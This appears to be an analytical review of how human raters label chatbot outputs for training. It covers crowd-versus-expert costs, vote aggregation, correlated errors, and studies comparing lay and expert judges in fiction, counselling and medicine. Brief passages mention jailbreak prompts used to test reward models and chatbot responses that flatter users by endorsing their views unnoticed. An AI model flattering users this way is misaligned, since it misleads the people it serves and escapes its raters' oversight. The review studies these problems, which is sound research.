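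### What the crowd costs

Pay rates in CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* allow a rough cost comparison. Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models, offered generalists $50 an hour and people with expertise in psychiatry up to $350. If everyone works at the same speed, seventeen generalists cost $850 for labels that one psychiatrist could supply just as accurately for $350.

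The crowd is cheaper only if fewer than seven generalists can match the expert. Seven raters who are each right 65% of the time reach 80% together, so 65% is roughly the break-even point. At 70%, five raters do better than the expert for $250. At 60%, the crowd would be cheaper only if generalists earned less than about $20 an hour or the psychiatrist took more than 2.4 times as long over each answer.

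These calculations favor the crowd because they use an expert rate of $350 an hour, which is a top rate. Mercor's average across its AI training jobs was $105 an hour, enough to pay about two generalists. Two votes are no more accurate than one, because ties have to be broken at random. An expert at $105 an hour is therefore a better choice than the crowd unless ordinary raters are already as accurate as she is.

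### Adding ordinary raters to an expert

Adding a couple of ordinary raters to an expert can make the labels less accurate when a simple majority vote decides them. An expert who is right 80% of the time and two raters who are each right 60% of the time reach only 74% together, because the two raters can outvote the expert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls unequal competence the main threat to the claim that larger groups are more reliable.

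The remedy is to weight the votes. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1981 that, when errors are independent and both options are equally likely to be correct, the best rule gives each voter a weight of

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The expert's vote has a weight of 1.39 and an ordinary rater's has a weight of 0.41, so hers counts for about 3.4 of theirs. Three ordinary raters can never overrule her, so adding them doesn't change the result. Five can overrule her only if all five disagree with her, and adding them raises accuracy from 80% to 80.7%.

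In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) worked out when a majority vote is as accurate as the ideal rule for combining labels. If raters are equally reliable, the two are equally accurate as long as the rarer label's share of the items exceeds the raters' error rate. Pairwise comparisons meet this condition if the developer shuffles the order of the responses, because each position then holds the better response about half the time. Labels for rare harms often don't meet it. In one simulation, 80% of items belonged to one class and three raters were each right 70% of the time. The majority vote was right on 78.6% of items and the ideal rule on 84.1%.

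With those numbers, the ideal rule accepts the rarer label only when all three raters agree on it. If that label is "harmful", the ideal rule misses about two-thirds of the harmful responses, while a plain majority misses about a fifth. A developer might sensibly prefer the majority rule despite its lower score.

### When most raters are wrong about the same items

When *p* is below one half, Condorcet's theorem implies that adding raters makes the majority less likely to be right. Suppose raters like warm answers so much that, on pairs where the warm answer hides a dangerous mistake, each is right only 40% of the time. The majority of eleven raters is then right 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2% of the time. Experiments are needed to find out how often lay raters share errors like this.

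Most batches of labelling work also contain easy items. A batch of 100 pairs, for example, might have 80 easy pairs and 20 with a hidden flaw. In this example, ordinary raters are right 70% of the time on the easy pairs and 40% on the flawed ones, while an expert is right 80% of the time on both. Seven ordinary raters at $50 each cost the same as one expert, a psychiatrist, at $350, so every option below has the same price.

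| Who labels | Easy pairs right (of 80) | Flawed pairs right (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Seven ordinary raters | 70 | 6 | 76 |
| Ordinary raters on easy pairs, expert on flawed pairs | 70 | 16 | 86 |

Hiring more ordinary raters helps only up to a point. With about thirty, the crowd gets nearly all the easy pairs right and occasionally gets a flawed pair right by chance, for a total of about 82. With more raters, the total falls back towards 80, as the crowd becomes certain to get every easy pair right and every flawed pair wrong. A huge crowd would therefore have about the same total as the expert, but all of its mistakes would concern hidden flaws, compared with only four of the expert's 20.

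Splitting the work between ordinary raters and experts gives the best result if the developer can tell which pairs contain a flawed answer before an expert has looked at them. Disagreement among the ordinary raters is an unreliable sign of a flaw, because they may disagree over two good answers, and they will all choose the wrong answer if its flaw is hidden well enough.

### When raters' errors are correlated

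Raters can make the same mistakes without speaking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes such as shared evidence, shared concepts and noise or heat in the room, and notes that secret ballots don't remove them. People who label chatbot answers all read the same two responses, usually with the same instructions, so their judgments have a common cause too.

Statisticians often express the loss as an effective number of raters. If the errors of *n* raters have an average pairwise correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average vote is 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be with independent errors. They therefore carry as much information as

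$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent raters. With a correlation of 0.2, seventeen raters are worth 4.0 and a hundred are worth 4.8. No number of them is worth more than 1/*ρ*, or five.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated how many independent labels a set of human or AI labels is worth. The tasks included judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had labelled each item. Ten human labels drawn from that pool were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, while labels from nine AI judges were worth 2.2 to 2.5. When all nine AI judges agreed on an item in the main dataset, they were wrong 9% of the time, though independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

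The human figures probably overstate human accuracy. Kohli counted a label as an error if it differed from the majority of the same 100 people, so any mistake most of them made counted as correct. Drawing labels at random from the pool also hides correlations between particular people, such as those between two raters who took the same training course.

The formula also doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, with the same caveat. Suppose our seventeen raters use their own judgement on half the items, and on the other half they all copy one website that is right 60% of the time. The correlation is 0.5 and the effective number is only 1.9, yet the majority is right 70% of the time, nearly as often as seven independent raters. But even a million such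 raters could not get above 80%, because they would still be right only 60% of the time on the items where they copy the website.

The effective number matters more directly when developers test whether one model is better than another. Ten labels on each of 100 pairs provide less evidence than 1,000 independent labels would. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference, while a test that treated each pair as one observation did not. Developers who buy many labels per pair should use the test that treats each pair as one observation.

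More accurate raters can also have more strongly correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found that three leading AI judges from different companies were right 91–93% of the time on one set of preference pairs, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The study tested only AI models, so the same may not hold for people.

Weaker judges might then be worth adding for variety. When the researchers added five smaller models to a panel of six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and majority accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The best three judges alone did better, at 93.3%. On a second dataset, where the leading models were only slightly better than the small ones, the mixed panel beat every other panel. This suggests that ordinary raters are worth adding to experts when the experts' advantage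 is small, though that is also when a developer has the least reason to pay for experts.

### Estimating reliability without gold labels

Weighted voting requires the developer to know how reliable each rater is. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way of estimating this from the labels alone. One common version starts by provisionally treating the majority label on each item as correct. For each provisional answer, it counts how often each rater gives each label. It then uses these error rates to recalculate the probable answers, giving more weight to the better raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

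The method can estimate each rater's accuracy from rates of agreement because reliable raters agree with other people more often. Suppose three raters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, with independent errors. The first agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, but those two agree with each other on only 52%. These three rates are enough to recover all three accuracies. If the first rater prefers one of two answers and the others prefer the second, the odds are 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, that the first rater is right, so the method selects that rater's answer despite the majority vote.

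However, the same agreement rates would appear if the three raters were right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time. The method rules this out only by assuming that raters are mostly right, which may be false for hidden flaws. If one expert and a very large crowd label the 100 pairs from before, the crowd's majority is right on the 80 easy pairs and wrong on the 20 flawed ones. The method measures raters against that majority, so it estimates an ordinary rater's accuracy at 68%, when it is really 64%. It also estimates the expert's accuracy at 68%, when it is really 80%, because it counts each flaw she spots as an error. It therefore gives everyone the same weight and keeps the majority's wrong labels.

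The method also assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is known. With Kohli's correlated AI judges, it did slightly worse than a plain majority vote on one dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on another (89.5% against 88.7%). Purificato and colleagues report larger differences with human labels. On one dataset the method was right 94.0% of the time, against 90.5% for the majority, but on another it was right only 50.2% of the time, about the same as chance, against 88.7% for the majority. A developer without any gold labels could not easily tell whether the method had improved on the majority or done worse.

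Newer methods apply the idea to pairwise comparisons. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, add a competence score *β* for each rater to the Bradley-Terry model, so that rater *s* prefers response *w* to response *l* with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta_s (r_w - r_l)\big)$$

where *r* is a response's quality. If the gap in quality is 0.85, a rater with a competence of 1 picks the better response 70% of the time, one with a competence of 0 tosses a coin, and one with a competence of −1 picks the worse response 70% of the time. The algorithm estimates quality and competence together.

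The method barely helped on a large dataset in which people had judged which of two faces was older, raising accuracy from 79.0% to 79.2%. The dataset's creators had already removed poor raters using gold labels, so there was little left to fix. The researchers also tested the method by adding fake raters who clicked at random, always chose the same side or deliberately gave wrong answers. Its rankings held up much better than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model's, even when these spammers made up 44% of the pool.

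Sincere raters who share a mistake are a different problem from spammers. Reversing the sign of every competence and quality score leaves all the predicted votes unchanged, so here too no one can tell from the comparisons alone that most raters are wrong. A single score per rater also can't represent a pharmacist who is excellent at judging answers about drug interactions but ordinary at judging poetry.

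### When raters want different things

The models so far assume that one answer in each pair is correct. Raters may also disagree because they want different things, and a standard reward model is trained without a record of who cast which vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They proved that a reward model fitted in the usual way ranks responses by a version of the Borda count, a voting rule, if data are unlimited and every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

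Suppose a chatbot can give a short answer, a full answer, or a padded answer that adds only filler to the full one. Sixty percent of raters want brevity and rank the answers short, full, padded. The other 40% want detail and rank them full, padded, short.

| Response | Preferred to short | Preferred to full | Preferred to padded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Full | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
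| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Raters prefer the short answer to each of the others by 60% to 40%, but the full answer has the highest average win rate. A reward model fitted to these votes scores the full answer about 0.31 above the short one, which implies that 58% of raters prefer it, when only 40% do. Training would then push the chatbot towards full answers. Without the padded answer, the short one would have won, so the outcome depends partly on which bad responses the developer happened to show raters.

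Raters can also gain under this rule by misreporting their preferences. If the raters who want brevity pretended to prefer the padded answer to the full one, the full answer's average would fall to 40% and the short answer would win.

With only two options, the majority always wins, which can be just as troubling. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most customers of a college admissions chatbot come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. If 80% of users each lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information and the other 20% gain 20, the average gain is 3.2 units, but the reward model learns to score answers higher when they leave the information out. They also proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because a vote doesn't show how much the voter cares.

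Giving raters different instructions can have the same effect as using different raters. The researchers trained reward models on Anthropic's 2022 data, which has some labels for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on both kinds. They then had a reward model predict a range of scores for each response and used the bottom of the range as the response's score. This cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

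Real training only approximates these conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey that restates the Borda result, notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can produce a vast range of responses, and it changes as the developer collects more data.

### Dividing a budget between cheap and expensive labels

Recent theoretical work studies how to combine cheap and expensive labels, though the cheap ones often come from AI models. *HyPAC* (2026) describes a method that sends easy items to cheap sources and hard ones to people. The user chooses a maximum overall error rate and the probability with which the method must stay below it. This is useful when all errors are about equally bad. But even if the overall error rate stays below 5%, all the mistakes could still be on items with hidden flaws.

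*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) derives a square-root rule for dividing human labels between questions that an AI model has already answered. The rule assigns more labels to questions that are important, cheap to label, or where the model's errors are hard to correct. Other things being equal, a question whose errors are four times as hard to correct gets about twice as many labels. Nobody knows this difficulty in advance, so the method estimates it as labels come in.

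Purificato and colleagues consider two groups of human raters. They assume that the groups are equally informative overall but make different kinds of mistakes, so their analysis doesn't cover experts who are more informative than other raters.

*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) comes closer to the choice between a crowd and an expert. In its model, a buyer can pay one unit to learn which of two AI-generated answers is preferable, or a higher price to learn both the true answer and the preference. If the true answer costs seven units, a budget of 700 buys 700 preferences, 100 true answers, or a mixture such as 350 preferences and 50 true answers. The analysis assumes the expensive answers are true, but if the expert in the earlier examples supplied them, about ten of those 50 would be wrong.

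## Experiments in which different groups judge the same outputs

The calculations above depend on how often ordinary raters are right and how often they share a mistake. Researchers can begin to find out by showing the same responses to two groups and comparing the labels, but this only measures how far the groups differ. Suppose experts and lay raters disagree on 30 of 100 pairs, and each pair has a better answer. On each of those 30 pairs, one group is right and the other is wrong, so the experts could be anywhere from 30 points more accurate than the lay raters to 30 points less. To tell which group is more accurate, researchers need an answer key, or at least a good reason to trust one group on that particular question.

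At WMT, an annual competition between machine translation systems, crowdworkers scored many of the entries. Freitag and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators reassess the leading systems from the 2020 competition for two language pairs. The professionals ranked the systems quite differently than the crowdworkers had and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. There is good reason to trust the professionals, who can compare a translation with the source text and point to each mistake. However, they also used a different method, marking individual errors in whole documents, so some of the difference in results may have come from the method rather than their training.

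### Creative writing

Fiction writing has no single correct answer, which makes it a hard test of whether training improves a person's judgement. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers: twenty sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and a summary of what the new passage should contain. The researchers paired each human passage with an AI passage in the style of the same author, which produced 150 pairs.

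The 28 writers then served as the trained readers but never judged their own work. The researchers recruited 516 general readers with college degrees through Prolific. Three trained readers and 19 general readers judged each pair, and nobody told them which passage came from an AI model. To judge quality, they chose the better-written passage. To judge style, they also read a passage by the original author and chose the closer imitation. They had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, and the researchers excluded people who rushed or had an AI model write their explanations.

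Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing an AI passage with the odds of choosing a human one. If readers choose the AI passage with probability *p*, the odds ratio is

$$\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The odds ratio is the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage, which makes the preferences look stronger than they were. For quality, the trained readers' odds ratio was 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eight-fold preference for human writing. But the square root of 0.13 is 0.36, so they chose the AI passage about 27% of the time and the human passage a little under three times as often. The table shows the share of choices that went to the AI passage, with the odds ratio in brackets.

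| AI model and question | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Prompted, style | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

The two groups reached opposite conclusions about the quality of the prompted models' outputs. The general readers agreed with one another barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.08, against 0.41 for the trained readers), so their 57% is a slight overall preference among people with very different tastes. Hiring more of them would make that preference easier to detect, but would not bring it into line with the trained readers' judgment.

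The trained readers seem to have objected to habits typical of AI writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written. Trained readers chose a passage less often the more confident Pangram was that AI had written it, but general readers did not. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the effect on trained readers, and clichés and two other features of style together accounted for about a quarter, which leaves most of it unexplained.

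For the second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, training a separate version on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Pangram now recognised only 3% of the passages, and the trained readers preferred the AI passages for both quality and style. This is good evidence that the readers had been responding to something in the writing in the first round. A general prejudice against machines would not have disappeared when the writing improved, and because the test was blind, readers could only have acted on such a prejudice by recognising the machine's style.

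The general readers still liked the AI passages more than the trained readers did. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) gives a different impression. It counts each pair once, by the majority vote of three experts or five lay judges. On quality, the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs with the prompted models, and the lay judges in 44.0%. With the fine-tuned models, the figures were 37.8% and 31.1%. The gap between the groups shrank from 38.7 points to 6.7 and was no longer statistically significant. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that even trained writers could no longer tell human and AI writing apart after fine-tuning.

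However, the second comparison rests on only 90 pairs, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the 6.7-point gap runs from about −7 to 21 points. That is consistent with no gap or a large one. The larger study collected 2,160 judgements of quality for the same condition and found a gap of 12 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Fine-tuning therefore narrowed the gap on quality but probably didn't close it. The two papers also aren't independent evidence about experts, because they use the same 28 writers and apparently the same expert judgements.

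The 2026 paper better explains why the groups differed. Its 131 lay judges tended to praise passages that were fluent, clearly organised and easy to follow. If a passage moved them, they usually said so without explaining how. The experts wrote longer explanations (126 words on average, against 79) and discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and what particular images contributed. One lay judge complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "unbearably long". Wallace is known for very long sentences, so the complaint is good evidence of what that reader enjoys but doesn't help much in judging whether the writer did what the assignment asked.

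These results don't show which group was right about quality. The trained readers agreed with one another more and pointed to evidence in the text, but they had all learned to write in similar programmes and were judging their peers' work. Some later doubted their own standards. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after revealing which passages the AI had written, and one worried that she had looked mainly for readability and had chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one.

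The style question comes closer to having a right answer, because readers could compare both imitations with the original. General readers split evenly on style when judging the prompted models, which suggests that they either missed differences that the trained readers saw or didn't think them important. On quality, which group is the better guide depends on whom the writing is for. A company that sells light fiction to the public has reason to care about general readers' preferences, which may well favour AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. A company that makes tools for novelists has more reason to listen to the trained readers.

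### Emotional support

People who turn to a chatbot in distress usually want comfort, but a counsellor would question some of the ways a chatbot can give it. Suppose a man writes that his sister missed his birthday because she is selfish. The chatbot can soothe him by saying that it must have hurt, reframe the event by suggesting that she may have had a reason he doesn't know about, or endorse his view by agreeing that she only thinks of herself. Endorsing his view may sound as kind as soothing him, but it could leave him angrier with his sister.

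Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested whether lay raters notice differences in how a model responds to people who are venting or asking for advice. They had GPT-5.6 Luna answer 2,991 such Reddit posts three times each: once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two AI judges scored the responses on nine behaviours, which the researchers grouped under soothing, reframing and endorsing. The friend and therapist responses both soothed more than the default ones, but the friend responses endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist responses endorsed less and reframed more.

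The researchers then had people rate the 90 responses to 30 of the posts. Two people from a university's professional counselling programme coded 60 of the responses. Another 94 American adults, recruited through Prolific, each read one post with its three responses, so each response had about three lay ratings. The lay raters used a simplified version of the counsellors' criteria, which told them what behaviours to look for.

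Both counsellors agreed that some form of endorsement was present in 30 instances across the 60 responses. A majority of the lay raters spotted 18 of these (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). They spotted 86% of the agreed instances of soothing and 67% of the agreed instances of reframing. False alarms about endorsement were less common, since the lay raters correctly marked it as absent 86% of the time.

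The lay raters also rated the three styles about equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the default on a scale from 0 to 4. They could tell the styles apart to some extent, and correctly identified which one they were reading 48% of the time, against 33% by chance. Raters in an ordinary pairwise comparison get no list of behaviours to check, so they would probably notice endorsement less often than these raters did.

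The 60% figure calls for some caution because the gold labels are uncertain. On endorsement, the two counsellors agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.40. Counting only the instances that both marked is sensible, but it leaves just 30. When Chi and colleagues compared average endorsement scores, the lay raters agreed with the counsellors about as well (0.41) as the counsellors had agreed with each other. Averages contain less noise than one person's scores, so this doesn't show that the lay raters are as reliable as a counsellor. The two AI judges agreed more closely with the counsellors' average, at 0.63 and 0.65.

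The helpfulness ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem. In the full set of responses, the friend agreed with the writer's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did. The two styles may therefore not have differed in this respect for most posts, so one would expect similar average ratings. A sharper test would compare the ratings of responses that endorsed the writer's view with those of responses that didn't, whatever their style.

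Endorsement isn't always a fault. The man's sister may really be selfish, and someone whose employer has cheated them may need to hear that it was wrong. Chi and colleagues make this point, and they did not measure whether endorsement left anyone worse off. Their experiment shows that lay raters often miss a behaviour that specialists can recognise. Whether the response was bad depends partly on what happened between the man and his sister, and he knows more about that than the counsellors do.

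### Medical answers

Taste matters less in judging whether medical advice could hurt someone. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) took 100 real questions from a German website where physicians answer patients. They put the same questions to ChatGPT, using the GPT-4 version available in August 2023, and removed phrases that would have revealed the source of each answer. Then 64 hospital and clinic patients rated both sets of answers for empathy and for whether the answer would have helped them. Fifteen physicians, three from each of five specialties, rated the answers in their own field. They also scored correctness and marked any advice they considered potentially harmful.

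Both groups preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of the website's physicians. On a scale from 1 to 5, the patients rated ChatGPT's answers 4.04 for usefulness and the physicians' 2.98. The specialists rated ChatGPT's answers 4.51 for correctness and the physicians' 3.55, and they marked fewer of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful. A developer who only wanted to know which source gave better answers on average could have asked either group.

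The groups disagreed about individual answers. Of ChatGPT's 100 answers, 16 were marked as potentially harmful by at least one specialist, mostly because they would lead to too much or too little treatment or testing, or left out something the patient should know. The specialists rated these answers lower than the rest for usefulness (3.93 against 4.59) and correctness (3.84 against 4.62), while the patients rated them just as highly as the others. Armbruster and colleagues call this alarming but don't blame the patients. Safety of this kind is a credence quality, which patients can't easily judge for themselves. To catch one of the problems, for example, a patient would have had to know that gallstones larger than 3 cm carry a higher risk of cancer.

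The contrast is less stark than it sounds. For 15 of the 16 answers, only one of the three specialists saw potential harm, so if the harm was there, the other two missed it too. The drop in the specialists' ratings is also partly built into the method, because the physician who marked an answer as harmful was one of the three who rated it. If that physician alone took two stars off, the average would fall by 0.67, about the size of the drop in usefulness. Nobody asked the patients about harm or correctness, so they may have thought an answer would help them while doubting part of it.

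Both groups may have shared a preference partly because of length. According to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, AI answers tend to be longer than physicians', and patients often appreciate the extra detail. Detail can make an answer more useful, but it can also make the answer look more thorough than it is.

Several smaller studies suggest that lay people rate medical answers generously and don't distinguish good ones from bad ones very well. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten lay people rated every model favourably, with little difference between models, and their ratings had no consistent relation to those of five physicians. Lay people found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete, but they trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians considered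 them more accurate. The lay raters were about 25 years old on average, and ten people are too few to show whether the two models differ in this way. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that lay trust either rises or falls with accuracy.

*Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) describes a system that puts information about diabetes into plain language. Ten people rated its answers, five of whom had a medical or healthcare background. The other five rated the answers much easier to understand (4.78 out of 5, against 3.50), probably because trained readers find simplified answers lacking in detail. The lay raters are the better judges of how easy the answers are to understand, because the answers were meant for people like them. A developer who followed the professionals' ratings might make the answers worse for patients. Trust hardly differed, at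 4.02 for the lay raters and 4.00 for the others.

Overall scores also tend to fall as medical training rises. *Artificial Intelligence for Individualized Radiological Dialogue*, which describes a radiology chatbot called RadioBot, reports median ratings of 4.43 from patients, 4.25 from residents and 3.78 from specialists. One reason may be that the groups apply different standards. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026) found that patients compare AI advice on type 2 diabetes with having no information, whereas physicians compare it with adequate clinical care. The two groups did not rate the same outputs, so the study can't show how far their scores differ. But different standards could lead patients to score an answer higher than physicians do even when both groups agree about what it contains, including any errors.

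Pairwise comparisons reduce this problem, which is partly why Chatbot Arena uses them. Patients and physicians also agree on some points. In *Between Knowledge and Care*, both groups accepted AI as a source of explanations but not as a clinical authority. One physician was happy for patients to bring AI printouts to the clinic but not for an AI system to tell them to change their insulin dose. Both groups also found the AI's advice emotionally lacking, which suggests patients don't need clinical training to notice that kind of fault.

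### Outsiders and the people who asked

Most studies that seem to compare experts with users actually compare experts with lay raters who didn't request the outputs they judged. Armbruster's raters were real patients, but they rated answers to other people's questions. The general readers had not asked for the passages they judged, and Chi's lay raters read about other people's problems. These studies find that people without training miss things, but they leave out what only the end user knows. They are useful evidence about hiring contractors, but much weaker evidence about asking users.

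Researchers can measure what outside raters are missing by giving them some of the user's knowledge. If the woman with the sore back replied to answer B that she had already tried paracetamol, an outside rater would learn that one of its suggestions was no use to her. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, tested the effect of such replies with 100 exchanges about film recommendations. Crowdworkers rated each recommendation from 0 to 100 for relevance, usefulness, interest and how well it was explained. Some saw only the user's request and the recommendation, while others also saw what the user wrote next. In one example, a user asks for something light but thought-provoking, like *Inception* or *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. The system suggests *The Matrix*, and the user replies that this wasn't what they had in mind.

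Seeing the user's reply lowered the crowdworkers' median usefulness score from 70 to 56. Without it, they scored usefulness much the same as relevance, apparently assuming that a film that matched the request would be useful. The reply showed them when the user had already watched the film or disliked something about it that the request hadn't mentioned. But fewer recommendations scored below 20 for usefulness, because users sometimes welcomed a film that hadn't seemed to fit their request. The median score for interest also rose, from 37 to 50.

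The reply also brought usefulness scores closer to two experts' ratings of how satisfied the user was, raising the correlation from 0.55 to 0.66. This is encouraging, but the experts were outsiders too, so their ratings were only estimates of the user's satisfaction. The crowdworkers were also instructed to rely on the reply when they judged usefulness, so their scores were bound to change somewhat. GPT-3.5, used as an AI judge with the same information, did not improve (its correlation went from 0.45 to 0.41), but it is much older than the models developers use now.

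Siro and colleagues also argue that seeing the user's reply helps outside raters agree, especially when a request is vague or complicated or the rater doesn't know the film. Their results support this only weakly. They split the exchanges at the median into high and low disagreement. For usefulness, 22 of the roughly 50 high-disagreement exchanges moved to the low half when raters could see the reply, but about 25 would have moved if disagreement varied at random from one set of raters to the next. Over all the exchanges, kappa for usefulness fell slightly, from 0.59 to 0.56.

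Agreement on relevance fell more clearly, from 0.70 to 0.57. Some crowdworkers gave a film a high relevance score because the user had accepted it, even though it didn't match the request, or a low score because the user disliked it, even though it did match. The user's reaction is good evidence of whether a response helped, but it can distract a rater judging whether the response answered the question. A developer could show raters the user's next message when they judge usefulness and hide it when they judge relevance or accuracy. If the woman on warfarin warmly thanked the assistant for answer A, her thanks should not affect the pharmacist's label.

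*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) compared outsiders with the people who had taken part in the conversations. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with unnamed AI models about topics such as money, politics and friends. Afterwards, they labelled each turn with their mood, what the model had done and what they would have liked it to do. The model used these labels to write a second response, and the participants wrote their ideal response. Participants then compared the three versions in pairs.

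In a small pilot, three outsiders read seven of the conversations and tried to predict the participants' labels. The weakest predicted the preferred response 50% of the time, no better than chance, and the strongest 72%. They did better on yes-or-no questions about what the participant would have wanted the model to do, at 74% to 81%. It may therefore be easier to tell what someone generally wants from a conversation than which of two responses they will prefer.

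AI models also had trouble predicting the participants' preferences. The best of eleven predicted 65% of them over all 200 conversations, and five tended to rank the three responses in the reverse of the participant's order. All eleven were better at describing what the original model had done than at identifying what the participant would have liked. Giving the models each participant's mood before the conversation and the results of several psychological questionnaires didn't raise most models' overall scores.

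This is the most direct evidence here for the user's advantage, but seven conversations and three outsiders are too few to show how large it is. The participants also differed from typical users because they belonged to the annotation team of Pareto, one of the two companies behind the study, and the researchers assigned their topics. Two of the three comparisons in each set included a response the participant had written, so some of the preferences that outsiders failed to predict may have come from participants favoring their own writing.

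More fundamentally, *AttuneBench* treats the participant's preference as correct. That makes sense for finding out what comforts someone, but it rules out the possibility Chi and colleagues were investigating. If a participant preferred a response that flattered him, an outsider who noticed the flattery and chose the other response would have been marked wrong.

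## Studies of how far experts agree with one another

If experts set the standard, the labels may depend on which experts the developer hires. Two pharmacists would almost certainly pick the same ibuprofen answer, but two psychiatrists might disagree about a reply to someone with suicidal thoughts. A developer who hired only one of them would not find out. Agreement was only moderate among trained readers judging fiction and among counsellors looking for endorsement, with kappas of about 0.4.

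### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how far psychiatrists agree when they score AI responses about mental health. They wrote prompts from imaginary users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and ADHD, and varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts. Three psychiatrists practised together with the scoring rubric for 90 minutes, then separately scored all 360 responses from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each one.

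The experts agreed poorly with one another. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) ranged from 0.09 for "boundaries" (how clearly a response explains the chatbot's limits and when to see a professional) to 0.30 for active listening. Researchers commonly regard anything below 0.40 as poor. Across all eight factors the ICC was 0.27, so only about a quarter of the variation in scores came from real differences between the responses.

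Averaging several experts' scores makes the result more stable. If one rater's scores have an ICC of *r*, the average of *k* raters has an ICC of

$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

The average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of 0.53, and the average of nine would reach 0.77, which counts as excellent. For boundaries, it would take 32 psychiatrists to reach that level. But a stable average is only useful if the psychiatrists are all trying to measure the same thing.

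Jafari and colleagues also measured how far the three scores for a response typically fell from their average. This figure is 0.44 points for scores of 4, 4 and 5, and 0.67 points for scores of 3, 4 and 5. The psychiatrists disagreed on every topic, with a figure of 0.60 for responses about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The researchers stress that suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could kill someone, divided the psychiatrists most, but responses about hallucinations divided them as much as those about suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD is probably not due to chance, but it is only 0.14 of a point.

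### Three views of good care

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists afterwards and concluded that each had a different view of good care. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt somebody, and was fairly content if it couldn't. Expert B worried that a safe reply could be so cold that the person would close the chat and not try again. Expert C wanted replies to suit people from different cultures, and wanted the chatbot to be frank about its limits. The average scores they gave were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64, respectively.

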